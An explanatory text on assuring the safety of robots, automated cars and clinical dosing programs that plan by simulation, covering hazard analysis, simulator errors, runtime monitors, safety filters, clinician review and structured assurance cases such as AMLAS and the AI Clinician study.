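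Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. The detailed comparison matches 13 FMEA hazards with 11 STPA hazards, which leaves eight that only FMEA found and 11 that only STPA found. The paper's summary gives nine for STPA instead of 11.

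Only STPA identified a malfunction due to wrong information from the object detector. Only FMEA identified poor performance by the operating system and an attacker posing as a measuring device. STPA also gave more detailed causes, such as delayed signals between parts. A different person carried out each analysis, so some of the differences may come from the analysts. Neither method identified any hazards from human error, possibly because the driver has little to do in this system.

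STPA is unfamiliar to many people, can take a lot of time and does not rate risks, according to *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*. *RL-STPA* (2026) points out that it also fits conventional software more easily than learned policies. Analysts can read the rule that makes a conventional program issue a command, but they have to infer a neural network's behaviour from tests. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* reviews comparisons, several of which recommend using STPA together with another method.

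### Failures around the decision loop

Applying both methods to the decision loop of a system that simulates alternatives gives at least eight kinds of failure:

| Failure | Robotic example | Clinical example | Means of detection | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong state estimate | The robot places a mug two centimetres from its real position | A contaminated blood sample gives a false glucose reading | Compare with a second sensor and with earlier readings | Plan for a range of plausible states, or measure again |
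| Missing action | The planner considers only grips from above, and the object needs one from the side | The program compares doses but never considers stopping the drug | Look for cases in which every candidate scores badly | Always include stopping, waiting and asking a person |
| Omitted variable | The simulator does not represent water on the floor | The program lacks a measure of kidney function, which affects how fast the drug leaves the body | Check whether errors cluster in certain conditions or patients | Add the variable, or exclude the conditions in which it matters |
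| Wrong response to an action | A box tips over when the simulator shows it sliding | Confounded records make a helpful drug look harmful | Test actions in random order, or use data from a randomised trial | Allow only actions with tested effects |
| Horizon too short | The robot puts down a crate that blocks its way out | The effects of successive insulin doses add up | Simulate whole sequences of actions | Look further ahead, and limit the total dose |
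| Wrong score | The score rewards speed, so the arm brushes past a hand | The score rewards normal blood pressure and ignores side effects | Measure harm separately from success | Set limits on harm that a good score cannot override |
| Late answer | A person steps into the path while the robot is planning | The dose advice uses a reading from four hours earlier | Put a time on every reading and a deadline on every plan | Discard late plans and use a fast backup |
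| Unheeded feedback | The force sensor shows an empty gripper, but the robot carries on to the shelf | The program repeats a dose although the patient is not responding as predicted | Compare each prediction with what happened | Stop or call for help after repeated surprises |

These failures can combine. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) discusses the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber automated car killed a pedestrian. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time the classification changed, the software predicted her path without using her earlier positions, which could have corrected its wrong state estimate. It therefore never established that she was crossing the road.

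### An unprotected left turn

*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a left turn across oncoming traffic to explain why a realistic world model can still lead to unsafe decisions. If a parked van hides part of the crossing, the car can wait, creep forward to see past the van, or accelerate through the turn. Most likely, nobody is behind the van.

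A planner that simulates only the most likely future can miss a less likely one that it should plan for. If there is a 3% chance that a pedestrian will step into the road, the planner won't simulate it. If it instead draws 20 futures at random, there is still a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) that the pedestrian doesn't step out in any of them. It would need to draw 99 futures to have a 95% chance of including at least one in which the pedestrian does.

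Ma and colleagues call this the likelihood–risk mismatch. They would reserve some simulations for unlikely futures that could change the decision, provided that evidence, such as a van blocking the view, supports them. Developers can check whether a future matters by removing it and seeing whether the ranking of actions changes. Simulating rare futures more often than they occur overstates their frequency, so the planner must also track their real probability.

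The car's movements also affect what other people do. Suppose drivers in the training data accelerated into the turn mostly when the oncoming driver had decided to let them go first. A model trained on these recordings would learn that oncoming cars slow down when the turning car accelerates. A planner that relied on this model might pull out in front of a driver who did not intend to slow down. This is another case of confounding. A model that accepts actions as inputs may still be wrong about what those actions would cause, a problem Ma and colleagues call the prediction–intervention mismatch.

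Their third problem, the horizon–accumulation mismatch, is that individually safe steps can form an unsafe sequence. A car that merges a little assertively may avoid a collision but force a series of cars behind it to brake hard. A car that keeps waiting may cause a deadlock or provoke other drivers into behaving less predictably.

The same thing can happen with insulin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each dose lowers glucose by 1 mmol/L an hour for four hours. A program looks one hour ahead and gives a dose whenever glucose is above 8. At 10, it gives a dose and predicts 9. An hour later it gives another and predicts 7, which is within the target band. Both predictions are correct, and the program gives no more insulin, but the two doses will lower glucose by another 5. The patient ends up at 2, which is severe hypoglycaemia.

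Looking four hours ahead would have prevented this failure. But errors tend to grow as a simulator predicts further ahead, and Ma and colleagues argue that a longer horizon is not enough. The system also needs to remember what it did, how the patient or traffic responded, and which of its assumptions proved wrong. These memories can go out of date, for example when a hospital changes its equipment, so the system must be able to revise or discard them.

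Ma and colleagues would also give the system more options than acting or not acting. At the left turn, it could complete the turn, adjust its timing, creep forward for a better view, wait, or abandon the turn. A humanoid robot carrying a load over a slippery floor could take the step, choose another route, test the floor with its foot, steady itself and wait, or abandon the step while keeping its balance. Waiting may not be safe for this robot, because it may have to shift its weight before it can stand still.

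Ma and colleagues' paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. They suggest testing such systems by measuring how often the systems accept an unsafe action and how often they hold back unnecessarily.

### Why the best-scoring simulation is often overrated

Even if a simulator's errors average out to zero, choosing the action with the best simulated score favours errors in that action's favour. Suppose ten actions are equally good, with a true score of 0. The simulator adds an independent error to each score, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The planner chooses the highest score, so the winner is overrated by the largest of the ten errors. On average, this is

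∫ x × 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54,

where φ is the normal curve and Φ(x) is the chance that an error is below x. The average rises to 2.51 with 100 actions and 3.24 with 1,000, and it doubles if the standard deviation doubles.

In this example, all ten actions are equally good, so the planner loses nothing by choosing any one of them. The harm comes from using the best score to decide whether to act. If the system acts only when that score is above 1, it will usually act, even though no action has a true value above 0.

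The effect is worse when the simulator is less accurate for some actions than for others. Suppose a robot has one familiar grip, which the simulator correctly scores at 0, and ten unfamiliar grips with a true score of −1. The simulator's errors for the unfamiliar grips have a standard deviation of 2. Each unfamiliar grip has a 31% chance of scoring above 0, but the chance that at least one does is about 97.5% (1 − 0.69¹⁰), so the robot would nearly always reject the familiar grip, which is the best one. Liu and colleagues' maze experiment showed a related effect, in which a longer search kept improving the predicted result after the actual result had stopped improving.

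One remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each grip's score. With a penalty of two standard deviations, the chance that the planner chooses an unfamiliar grip falls from 97.5% to about 6%. This requires a good estimate of the standard deviation, and it can make the robot reject an unfamiliar grip that is better.

Another remedy is to simulate the winner again. Suppose 16 grips each have an 80% chance of success, and the robot tries each one 64 times in simulation. The winner will typically succeed in about 88% of its attempts by luck. In 64 fresh attempts, its expected success rate would be 80%. But new runs correct only for luck. If the simulator gives the object too much friction, every new run will repeat the error.

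### When one simulator both plans and judges

Testing a robot in the same simulator that its planner uses can't reveal the simulator's errors. Suppose that gripping a mug by the rim works 90% of the time, both in reality and in the simulator. Gripping its smooth side works 50% of the time in reality but 95% of the time in the simulator, because the simulated friction is too high, so the planner chooses the side. Developers who test the robot in that simulator will measure a success rate of about 95%, and more runs will make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the real 50%.

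The planner makes the problem worse because it searches for high scores, which leads it towards actions the simulator overrates. A simulator that is accurate for 99% of possible actions could therefore be wrong about much more than 1% of the actions the robot chooses. For example, if a robot used DreamTrue without its extra training to both plan and check its grasps, it could approve many that would miss.

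The same applies to a checker that runs during operation. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 decisions, and the checker misses one dangerous action in 20. If their errors are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in 20,000 decisions. Now suppose half of the dangerous proposals come from an error in a simulator that the checker also uses, so the checker misses all of those. A dangerous action then gets through about once in 1,900 decisions, roughly ten times as often.

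A single point of failure is a part whose failure can defeat the whole system. *The Safety of Autonomy* stresses that developers of autonomous systems still have to find and remove such points, or limit their effects. Adding a second simulator may not be enough to do this, because the two can share a flaw. Two physics engines will produce the same error if both use the same wrong friction value, and two models of a drug will share confounding if both were trained on the same hospital records. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, accept that systems with diverse parts are generally more reliable, but say it is hard to show how much diversity helps in a particular case. To estimate it, developers can introduce known faults and count how many get past both parts.

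### Structural Causal World Models

A hazard analysis can be no more accurate than its account of what affects what. Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026), in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, propose writing this account as a structural causal model, which software could then check. The model would describe the environment, the context, the system's condition and its safe operating limits. These models are meant for analysing and monitoring a system, whereas the world models in earlier sections predict images or movements.

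An invented example shows how a causal model could help. A car must be able to stop within the distance at which it can detect a pedestrian. With a reaction time of half a second, a speed of v metres per second and braking of a metres per second squared, the stopping distance is

0.5v + v² / 2a.

Suppose heavy rain reduces the detection distance to 20 metres. If the car could still brake as it does on a dry road (a = 6), it could safely travel at up to 12.8 metres per second. But rain also makes the road slippery and reduces a to 4. The car would then need about 27 metres to stop from that speed, so the safe limit drops to 10.8 metres per second.

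Rain affects both the camera's detection distance and the brakes, and engineers who consider the two separately could miss the combined effect. In a causal model, arrows run from rain to both detection distance and braking. When an engineer sets the rain to heavy, the software changes both and recalculates the speed limit. The engineer can also trace the limit back to the assumptions behind it.

Zou points out that the perception system, planner, simulator, monitor and safety case may each contain different assumptions about uncertainty and operating limits. A single causal model could make these differences easier to find, but it would also give them all a shared source of error. For example, if nobody includes oil on the road in the model, neither the hazard analysis nor the monitor will account for it.

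The evidence so far is limited. Zou and colleagues describe the method as suitable for any field, but they illustrate it with hazard analysis and safety requirements for automated driving and give no clinical example. A useful test would give separate teams the same robot or dosing program, let only some of them use a causal model, and compare the hazards each team finds with the failures that later occur.

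### Support checks and uncertainty estimates

A support check compares the present case with the data used to build the simulator. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes using a kernel method to derive from data a system's operating domain, the conditions under which it is meant to be safe. In general, a kernel converts the distance between two cases into a similarity score. A case counts as familiar if it is close to many recorded cases, and as outside the domain if it is far from all of them.

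The check has to cover the action as well as the state. A 70-year-old with poor kidney function may resemble hundreds of patients in the records, none of whom received the dose the program is evaluating. The check also depends on which variables the data contain. If a camera can't distinguish a wet mug from a dry one, the check may rate both as equally familiar.

To detect unfamiliar images, developers often train a network to compress and reconstruct each image. The network usually reconstructs images like those in its training data well and unfamiliar ones poorly. Jha and colleagues consider such checks prudent but say they contribute little to assurance, because changing a few pixels can often defeat them.

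Developers can also estimate how uncertain the simulator's predictions are. Some uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, such as which way a dropped box will bounce, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data may reduce. A common way to estimate it is to train several versions of the simulator and measure how much their predictions differ. Large differences are a good reason to be cautious, but small ones are weaker evidence that the predictions are reliable, because all the versions may have learned the same mistake from the same data.

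Calibration does not solve this problem. Suppose a car's model predicts a 2% chance of a near miss on each turn, and near misses do occur on 2% of turns. The model is perfectly calibrated. But it does not represent ice. On the 90% of turns without ice, the rate is 1%, and on the 10% with ice it is 11%:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%.

The model gives the same prediction for both, so adjusting its probabilities can't separate them. If the car moves to a city where every road is icy, the developers could recalibrate the model to 11%, but only after the near misses had revealed the problem. A model that contains no pedestrians behind parked vans is worse still, because it has no event whose probability they could correct. Ma and colleagues therefore want safety conclusions to include the assumptions they depend on, and want the system to check those assumptions as it runs.

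To find missing variables, developers can examine errors by place, season, operator or patient group, and ask people who know the work what the model leaves out. A hazard analysis helps because it starts from possible harm rather than from the variables already in the model. The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when no part is faulty.

### Why a monitor also needs a trustworthy model

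A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the conditions for trusting the system still hold. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes a monitor that estimates the probability that a robot has left its operating domain. The uncertainty affects how cautious the limits are, but the final decision follows a fixed rule. If the robot leaves the domain, guarantees that depended on it staying inside no longer apply, and the monitor triggers a move to a low-risk state. The domain can include rules as well as physical limits. For example, a robot may be able to drive along a crowded hospital corridor but not be permitted to at certain hours.

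Jha and colleagues distinguish between independent and integrated monitors. An independent monitor uses its own sensors and has little information about the main system's plan. It suits simple jobs, such as braking at the last second or checking that a car is still on a motorway in daylight. But it can interfere with a good plan. If a car moves aside to give a cyclist more room, an independent lane-keeping monitor may steer it back towards the cyclist.

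An integrated monitor checks the whole plan several steps ahead, so it needs a detailed model of the surroundings. Jha and colleagues explain why this model is hard to provide. A model built with conventional software will probably be less accurate than the main system's and cause false alarms. If it were as accurate, the main system could use it too. If the monitor uses machine learning, its developers have to justify trusting that as well. A second learned system would also be expensive and would probably receive less development and testing than the first.

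They therefore propose concentrating on one model that the planner and monitor share, or nearly share, and continuously checking it against the world. The system uses the model to predict what its sensors will detect next. A small difference between the prediction and the reading suggests that the model is still accurate. A large difference could mean a faulty sensor, an error in the model or an unexpected event. For example, if an overturned truck blocks the view of cars that the system was tracking, their disappearance causes a large difference even if the software fails to recognise the truck.

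This check misses objects that the system can't detect. If the system can't detect red cars, for example, its model will contain none. It will predict none and its sensors will report none, so the difference will be zero until the system hits one. Jha and colleagues would look for such faults before deployment by giving the software simulated scenes with known contents and comparing its model with each scene. But this works only if the simulated scenes include red cars and render them realistically.

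A dosing program can use the same check. STAR predicts a range for the next glucose reading, and even with a perfect model, about 10% of readings would fall outside a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. At 12 readings a day, an alarm for every such reading would produce more than one false alarm a day. If the errors are independent, requiring two such readings in a row reduces false alarms to about one every nine days, but it delays the response to a real change by one reading.

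Comparing predictions with outcomes also tests only the actions that the system takes. If a simulator overrates a bad dose, the program may choose it, and the poor result can reveal the error. But if the simulator underrates a good dose, the program will reject it, and the error will stay hidden unless someone tries that dose anyway.

Jha and colleagues also suggest adding objects that might be present but hidden, which they call ghosts. At the left turn, the system would add a possible pedestrian behind the van and choose a movement that is safe whether or not the pedestrian exists. They argue that mistakes in this reasoning can't make the model less safe because ghosts only reduce the planner's options, but this is true only if the remaining options are safe. Too many ghosts could make a car stop suddenly in traffic or wait until other drivers lose patience. The paper presents no mathematics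 or case study, so we don't know how often this would happen.

### Filters, backups and abstention

A safety filter accepts, changes or rejects each action the planner proposes before the machine carries it out. For a robot arm, the filter might slow any movement that would leave too little distance to stop before reaching a person. For a dosing program, it might cap the insulin rate and block an increase when the last glucose reading is too old.

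Simple limits like these are easy to test, and they work even if the planner's simulator is wrong. But they catch only large errors. A cap set for all patients will not stop an ordinary dose that is too high for a particular patient. A more detailed filter can simulate the proposed action and check its consequences, but as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, it then depends on the accuracy of its model.

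Ma and colleagues list four things to check before an action goes ahead: whether the observations are recent, whether the model applies to the situation, whether evidence supports the estimated risk, and whether a backup is available. The backup has to be checked first, because stopping partway through an action may not be safe. A car can wait safely before a left turn, but if it stops halfway through, it may block the oncoming lane. Likewise, switching off an insulin pump does not remove the insulin already in the patient's body.

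A backup controller takes over when the main system fails or the filter rejects its plan. It should be simple enough to test thoroughly and fast enough to act in time. It also has to work when the simulator returns nothing usable, as happened in some of Pulse's ventilator runs. The backup may be a controlled stop for a robot arm, or the hospital's ordinary written protocol for a dosing program. The protocol works only if staff still know how to use it.

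Bloomfield and Rushby discuss automatic emergency braking as a backup for automated cars. It needs little more than a radar and a model of how the car slows down, so engineers can provide strong evidence that it works under narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But it does nothing about other hazards, and it can brake unnecessarily or harshly, which may cause a rear-end collision.

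One recommended safeguard is an intermediate safety system that reduces the demands on the emergency brakes. Suppose the main system mistakes a solid object for a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency system would brake hard at the last moment. An intermediate system could change lanes earlier, even if it had identified only a possible obstruction. Engineers can't fully assure this system because it also uses machine learning, but it is meant to make emergencies less frequent, and the brakes remain available if it fails.

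Abstention means the system declines to choose. A simple rule compares the expected harm of acting with the harm of asking for help. If dropping an instrument is scored as 100 units of harm and calling a person as 5, the robot should call when the chance of a drop exceeds 5%. The rule fails if the simulator estimates the chance at 1% when it is 20%, so abstention needs both a threshold and support checks, which test whether the simulator's data cover the situation.

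A warehouse robot can usually abstain safely by leaving a box where it is, but a patient in septic shock continues to deteriorate while a program declines to give advice, so the hospital has to decide in advance who takes over and how quickly. Developers should also measure the results of these handovers, because a program that abstains in the hardest 20% of cases may be very accurate in the rest while leaving the hardest cases to a doctor with little time.

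### Why clinician review can fail

Many clinical systems rely on a doctor or nurse to catch bad advice. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* applies STPA to this arrangement and treats both the clinician and the program as controllers that can make unsafe decisions. The causes it considers include misleading explanations, incomplete feedback, misunderstanding how the program works, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily.

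Suppose that 20 of a program's 1,000 recommendations are dangerous, and that clinicians reject 60% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the good ones. They would stop 12 dangerous recommendations and let eight through, but they would also reject 49 good ones. Their review makes patients safer overall only if it prevents more harm in the 12 cases than it causes in the 49.

An explanation can make clinicians less likely to notice an error. A program might show a graph of the patient's blood pressure improving under the recommended dose, but the graph comes from the same simulator that chose the dose, so it can look convincing even when the simulator is wrong. Clinicians also see only what happens after the treatment they give, so even long experience may not teach them when the program's comparisons between treatments are wrong.

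Clinicians review advice more effectively if they have information that the program lacks and enough time to use it. For instance, a nurse at the bedside may know that the feed is about to stop. If the program lists the readings and assumptions behind its recommendation, with their times, the nurse can see that the recommendation assumes continued feeding. A hospital can also ask clinicians to record their own choice before they see the advice, at least for a sample of cases, to measure how often the advice changes their minds.

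Hospitals can test how well clinicians catch a system's errors by inserting known errors into simulated cases and counting how many the clinicians find. The cases should include plausible errors, because an insulin dose 50% too high is harder to notice than one ten times too high. The test should also reproduce the normal workload. A doctor who finds most errors in a quiet room may find far fewer at the end of a night shift with several alarms sounding.

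## Building the assurance case

After hazard analysis and testing, a developer may have thousands of simulated runs, a few hundred real trials and a list of safeguards. Someone has to decide whether this is enough to let the system work near people or advise on patients. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that others can check it. The *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) from SCSC, a British network of safety engineers, says the case should also record known deficiencies and the limits within which the reasoning holds.

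### Claims, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the arm drops fewer than one mug in 100". Evidence is a record that establishes facts, such as a log of 300 trials without a drop. An argument is the rule that links the evidence to the claim. In this example, the argument is the rule of three, together with the assumption that the trials were independent and resembled the arm's real work.

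A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or inadequately supported. A dropped mug at another site counts directly against the claim. If every mug in the trials was dry, the log is still accurate, but the argument does not cover wet mugs. If staff forgot to log some failures, the evidence is unreliable. Developers can respond with new evidence, narrow the claim to dry mugs, or record the doubt and explain why they accept it.

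In notes on the website of the research institute SRI, the computer scientist John Rushby suggests that reviewers should judge evidence and reasoning by different standards. Evidence can vary in strength, but the subclaims together should guarantee the claim above them by simple logic. To check a step, a reviewer can assume that every subclaim is true and look for a way the claim above them could still be false. For example, a case might say that a robot arm is safe because its scanner detects everyone who comes too close. Even if the scanner works perfectly, the arm could hit someone because it takes too long to stop, so the case needs another subclaim that the arm stops in time.

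Many engineers draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. Each claim, or goal, is a rectangle, with the main claim at the top. A parallelogram explains how the engineers divided a goal into smaller ones, for example by hazard. Circles at the bottom refer to evidence, boxes with rounded ends give the context, and ovals state assumptions and justifications. A diamond under a goal means nobody has supported it yet. Arrows connect each goal to its support, so if a test is flawed, a reviewer can follow the arrows up to every claim that depends on it.

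### A robot arm that works near people

As an invented example, take an arm that lifts goods from a bin at a packing table while people work within its reach. It simulates several hundred grasps and carries out the best one. The top claim is:

"When lifting dry, rigid items of up to 2 kg at an indoor packing table, with trained adults nearby, the arm injures someone at most once in 100,000 hours of operation."

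The developers state the operating domain and the acceptable level of risk in the claim. They have to justify that level, for instance by comparing it with the injury rate among people who do the same job by hand.

By the rule of three, testing this claim directly would take 300,000 hours without an injury, or 34 years with one arm. Dividing the claim makes the task manageable. Suppose the arm makes 100 grasps an hour, that at most one planned movement in 1,000 would injure someone if nothing stopped it, and that a safety scanner fails to stop at most one in 10,000 of those movements. The injury rate is then at most

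100 × 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000 per hour.

To support the first limit with 95% confidence, the developers need 3,000 grasps without a dangerous plan, which takes 30 hours. To support the second, they need 30,000 staged approaches without a miss, which takes 250 hours if a machine-driven dummy approaches every 30 seconds. The calculation assumes that the scanner is no more likely to fail when the plan is dangerous than at other times.

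The argument rests on five subclaims:

1. The developers have identified the hazards and set requirements that control each one.
2. The simulator is accurate enough to rank grasps within the operating domain.
3. Choosing the best simulated grasp does not favour grasps whose scores are wrong.
4. Monitors detect departures from the assumed conditions in time for the arm to reach a safe state.
5. Any change to the arm, its software or its surroundings triggers a review of the claims it affects.

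The evidence for the first subclaim is a hazard analysis that links every hazard to a requirement and a test. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a project that did similar work for a robotic arm that captures space debris. The project's 20 requirements covered tasks such as choosing a grasp point, avoiding collisions and applying the right force.

The strongest defeater is a hazard that nobody thought of. Developers can estimate how many hazards they have missed by having two teams look for them separately. If one team finds 20 hazards and the other finds 15, with 12 in common, they have found 23 in total. The capture-recapture method, which biologists use to count animals, gives an estimate of 20 × 15 / 12 = 25 hazards, so about two are probably missing. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious hazards and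 miss the obscure ones.

To check the simulator, the team compares simulated and real results for randomly chosen grasps, including ones the planner would reject. It also tests whether the simulator reproduces known drops. The main defeater is a change in the goods. If a supplier switches to glossy packaging, the simulated friction will be too high, and the earlier trials will not reveal it. The team could test samples of new stock each week and have the arm leave unfamiliar packaging for a person.

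The third subclaim needs a separate comparison that covers only the grasps the planner chooses. Suppose the simulator predicts 70% success for 1,000 random grasps, and 70% succeed. For 1,000 chosen grasps, the simulator predicts 96% success, but only 84% succeed. The simulator is accurate on average for random grasps, but the planner tends to choose grasps whose success the simulator overestimates, so the third subclaim is false.

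A later decision to simulate more grasps would be the strongest reason to doubt a good result, and the team would then have to repeat the comparison on the real arm.

The staged approaches provide evidence for the monitors, and so do tests in which engineers deliberately introduce faults. In the debris project, monitors detected such faults. The tests also showed that requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation could exceed the limits of the physical hardware, so the packing arm's monitors need testing on the real arm.

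The strongest defeater is a shared cause of failure, such as sunlight from a loading door that blinds both the planner's camera and the scanner. If this happens in only 1% of dangerous plans, the injury rate rises to about one per 1,000 hours, a hundred times the limit. The developers should therefore repeat the staged approaches in the conditions where the planner makes dangerous plans.

Version records support the last subclaim, and the developers can test the process by making a small unannounced change and checking that a review follows. The main defeater is a change that nobody reports. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may update an AI model outside the system owner's control. To guard against this, the developers could program the arm not to start if any part of its software differs from the approved version.

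### What changes for a sepsis adviser

Suppose a program simulates doses of fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis and recommends one to a doctor. A fixed limit on deaths would make little sense, because over 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. The top claim must be comparative: "For adults with sepsis in this intensive care unit, giving doctors the advice leads to no more deaths or serious complications than usual care."

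A randomised trial can test this claim directly, but only to a certain precision. If 40% of patients die with or without the advice, a trial needs about 4,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a three-point rise in mortality. Ruling out a one-point rise takes about 38,000 in each group. The hospital therefore still needs the subclaims:

| Subclaim | Evidence for the adviser | Strongest defeater |
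|---|---|---|
| Hazards identified and controlled | Hazard analysis with intensive care staff | Doctors disagree about which doses are dangerous |
| Simulator adequate | Tests against records, and trials of particular doses | Something that nobody recorded affected both the dose and the outcome |
| Selection does not exploit errors | Doses limited to those with enough records, and a trial of the advice | Confounding makes some doses look better than they are, and the program chooses those |
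| Monitors catch departures | Checks for old or missing readings, and tests of whether doctors reject bad advice | The doctor on duty is too busy to notice |
| Changes trigger review | Version records, and a review when treatment guidelines change | Doctors follow the advice, so new records no longer show what they would have done without it |

The disagreement about doses affects the whole assurance case. Doctors traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, but it is increasingly clear that no single target suits every patient. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes an experiment with staff in a simulated intensive care unit, for which an independent panel of specialists confirmed that the "unsafe" recommendations were inappropriate. A panel makes the requirement less arbitrary but can't show that following it would save lives.

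*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* gives an example of missing data. Hospitals can't record some of patients' fluid loss electronically, so a program may recommend more fluid for a patient who the doctor can see already has too much. The robot team could install another sensor and repeat the grasp, but the hospital has to state the assumption of no unmeasured confounding in the assurance case and rely on the doctor to notice when it fails.

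That safeguard is weakest when the program is meant to improve on current practice, because when its advice differs from what the doctor would have done, the doctor can't easily tell whether it is a better treatment or a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* accepts decision support for now but calls for stronger evidence before such programs act without supervision, because most of the existing evidence is retrospective.

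### York's methods

Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for building cases like these. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) cover a single learned component, such as the network that locates objects for the packing arm. The component's developers work through six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. AMLAS provides patterns for the safety argument, and the developers fill these in with their own evidence. Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025) give a more recent account of the method in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*.

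The second method, SACE, applies to a whole system in its surroundings. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method, with version 1.1 published in July. For the packing arm, developers would use SACE to make the safety argument about the scanner, the stopping distance, the table layout and the people nearby. From this, they would work out how accurate the object-locating network has to be, then use AMLAS to show that it is accurate enough. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* describes the BIG Argument, which combines both methods with a third that deals with ethics.

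Simulation evidence is less well covered. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to programs that learn by trial and error, using a delivery vehicle as the example. It leaves to future work how to produce assurance evidence for a robot that trains in simulation before operating in the real world. It also notes that the AMLAS stages overlap for such programs. The reward function, which developers write during training, influences which situations the program explores and so what data it learns from.

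York's general rule is that a simulation must represent the real world well enough for its use. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.7 Using simulation* gives the example of engineers testing a vehicle's sensors, who need realistic raw sensor data and weather effects but not a detailed model of how the vehicle moves. For the packing arm's planner, the simulator must model friction and contact accurately, but lighting hardly matters. If the team also used the simulator to test whether the camera detects people, accurate lighting would be essential, and the evidence about friction would not help.

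### The AI Clinician's safety case

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, the sepsis program that learned doses of fluid and vasopressors from Boston hospital records. There was no agreed standard for safe dosing and no simulator good enough to explore the limits without risk to patients. The team therefore used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazardous decisions, covering too much and too little of each treatment.

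The researchers counted how often doctors had made these decisions in 984,269 data points. Pressures are in mmHg. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation.

| Hazardous decision | Data points where it was possible | Doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| A: little or no fluid and no vasopressor, with mean arterial pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
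| B: the highest vasopressor dose, with mean arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C: no fluid, with mean arterial pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| D: the highest fluid dose, with mean arterial pressure of at least 75, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid and central venous pressure of at least 15 | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

The safety requirement was that the program make these unsafe decisions less often than the doctors. Festor and colleagues tested whether the two had the same underlying rate of unsafe decisions at a range of blood pressure thresholds. The program's rate was significantly lower for A, B and D, but not for C, which had very few cases. The test treats decisions as independent, although many came from the same patients, so the differences are less certain than the p-values indicate.

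Festor and colleagues then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, an amount found by trial and error. Doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original program would have made 20,079, and the retrained one 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors. The retrained program's estimated value fell slightly in off-policy evaluation, which the team expected because the score now included the penalties.

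The improvement is small, since about 88% of the hazardous decisions remained. One likely reason is that the program sorts patients into 750 states and recommends one dose for each state. A patient with a pressure of 54 may share a state with patients whose pressure is 60. A filter that checked the actual readings could block all four decisions, but the developers would have to justify the replacement doses. The counts come from the training data, so they do not show how the retrained program would perform with new patients.

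Some of the decisions may not have been mistakes. Doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were less ill by other measures, so they may have judged that these patients could tolerate it. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure. Some dying patients may also have remained in the data, although the team tried to exclude them.

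The retrained program recommended low doses of vasopressors more often, possibly to correct untreated low blood pressure. If some of those patients did not need treatment, the change could have added a hazard that none of the four scenarios would detect.

Festor and colleagues did not assess whether patients did better after "safe" decisions than after "unsafe" ones. They left out the data and deployment stages of AMLAS, and known hazards such as giving fluid quickly to patients with heart failure. They call their approach necessary but not sufficient, and describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that nobody should use as it is. The study shows how to turn a hazard into a requirement and a test, but it does not show that the AI Clinician is safe to use.

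### Uncertainty in the argument

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, examine why it is hard to reach the same level of assurance for autonomous AI systems as for conventional ones. They trace the gaps in assurance to uncertainty in the assurance argument, which differs from uncertainty in a prediction. For example, a simulator may give a precise range for a box's friction while nobody knows whether the developers tested the right boxes. They propose combining several extensions to conventional methods, which they expect to reduce the gaps but not necessarily close them.

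The conventional approach follows a set of principles, often called "4+1", that Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, drew from software safety standards and good practice:

1. Define safety requirements for the software's contribution to each hazard.
2. Preserve the intent of those requirements when breaking them down into detailed ones.
3. Show that the software satisfies them.
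4. Identify and control any hazardous behaviour of the software.

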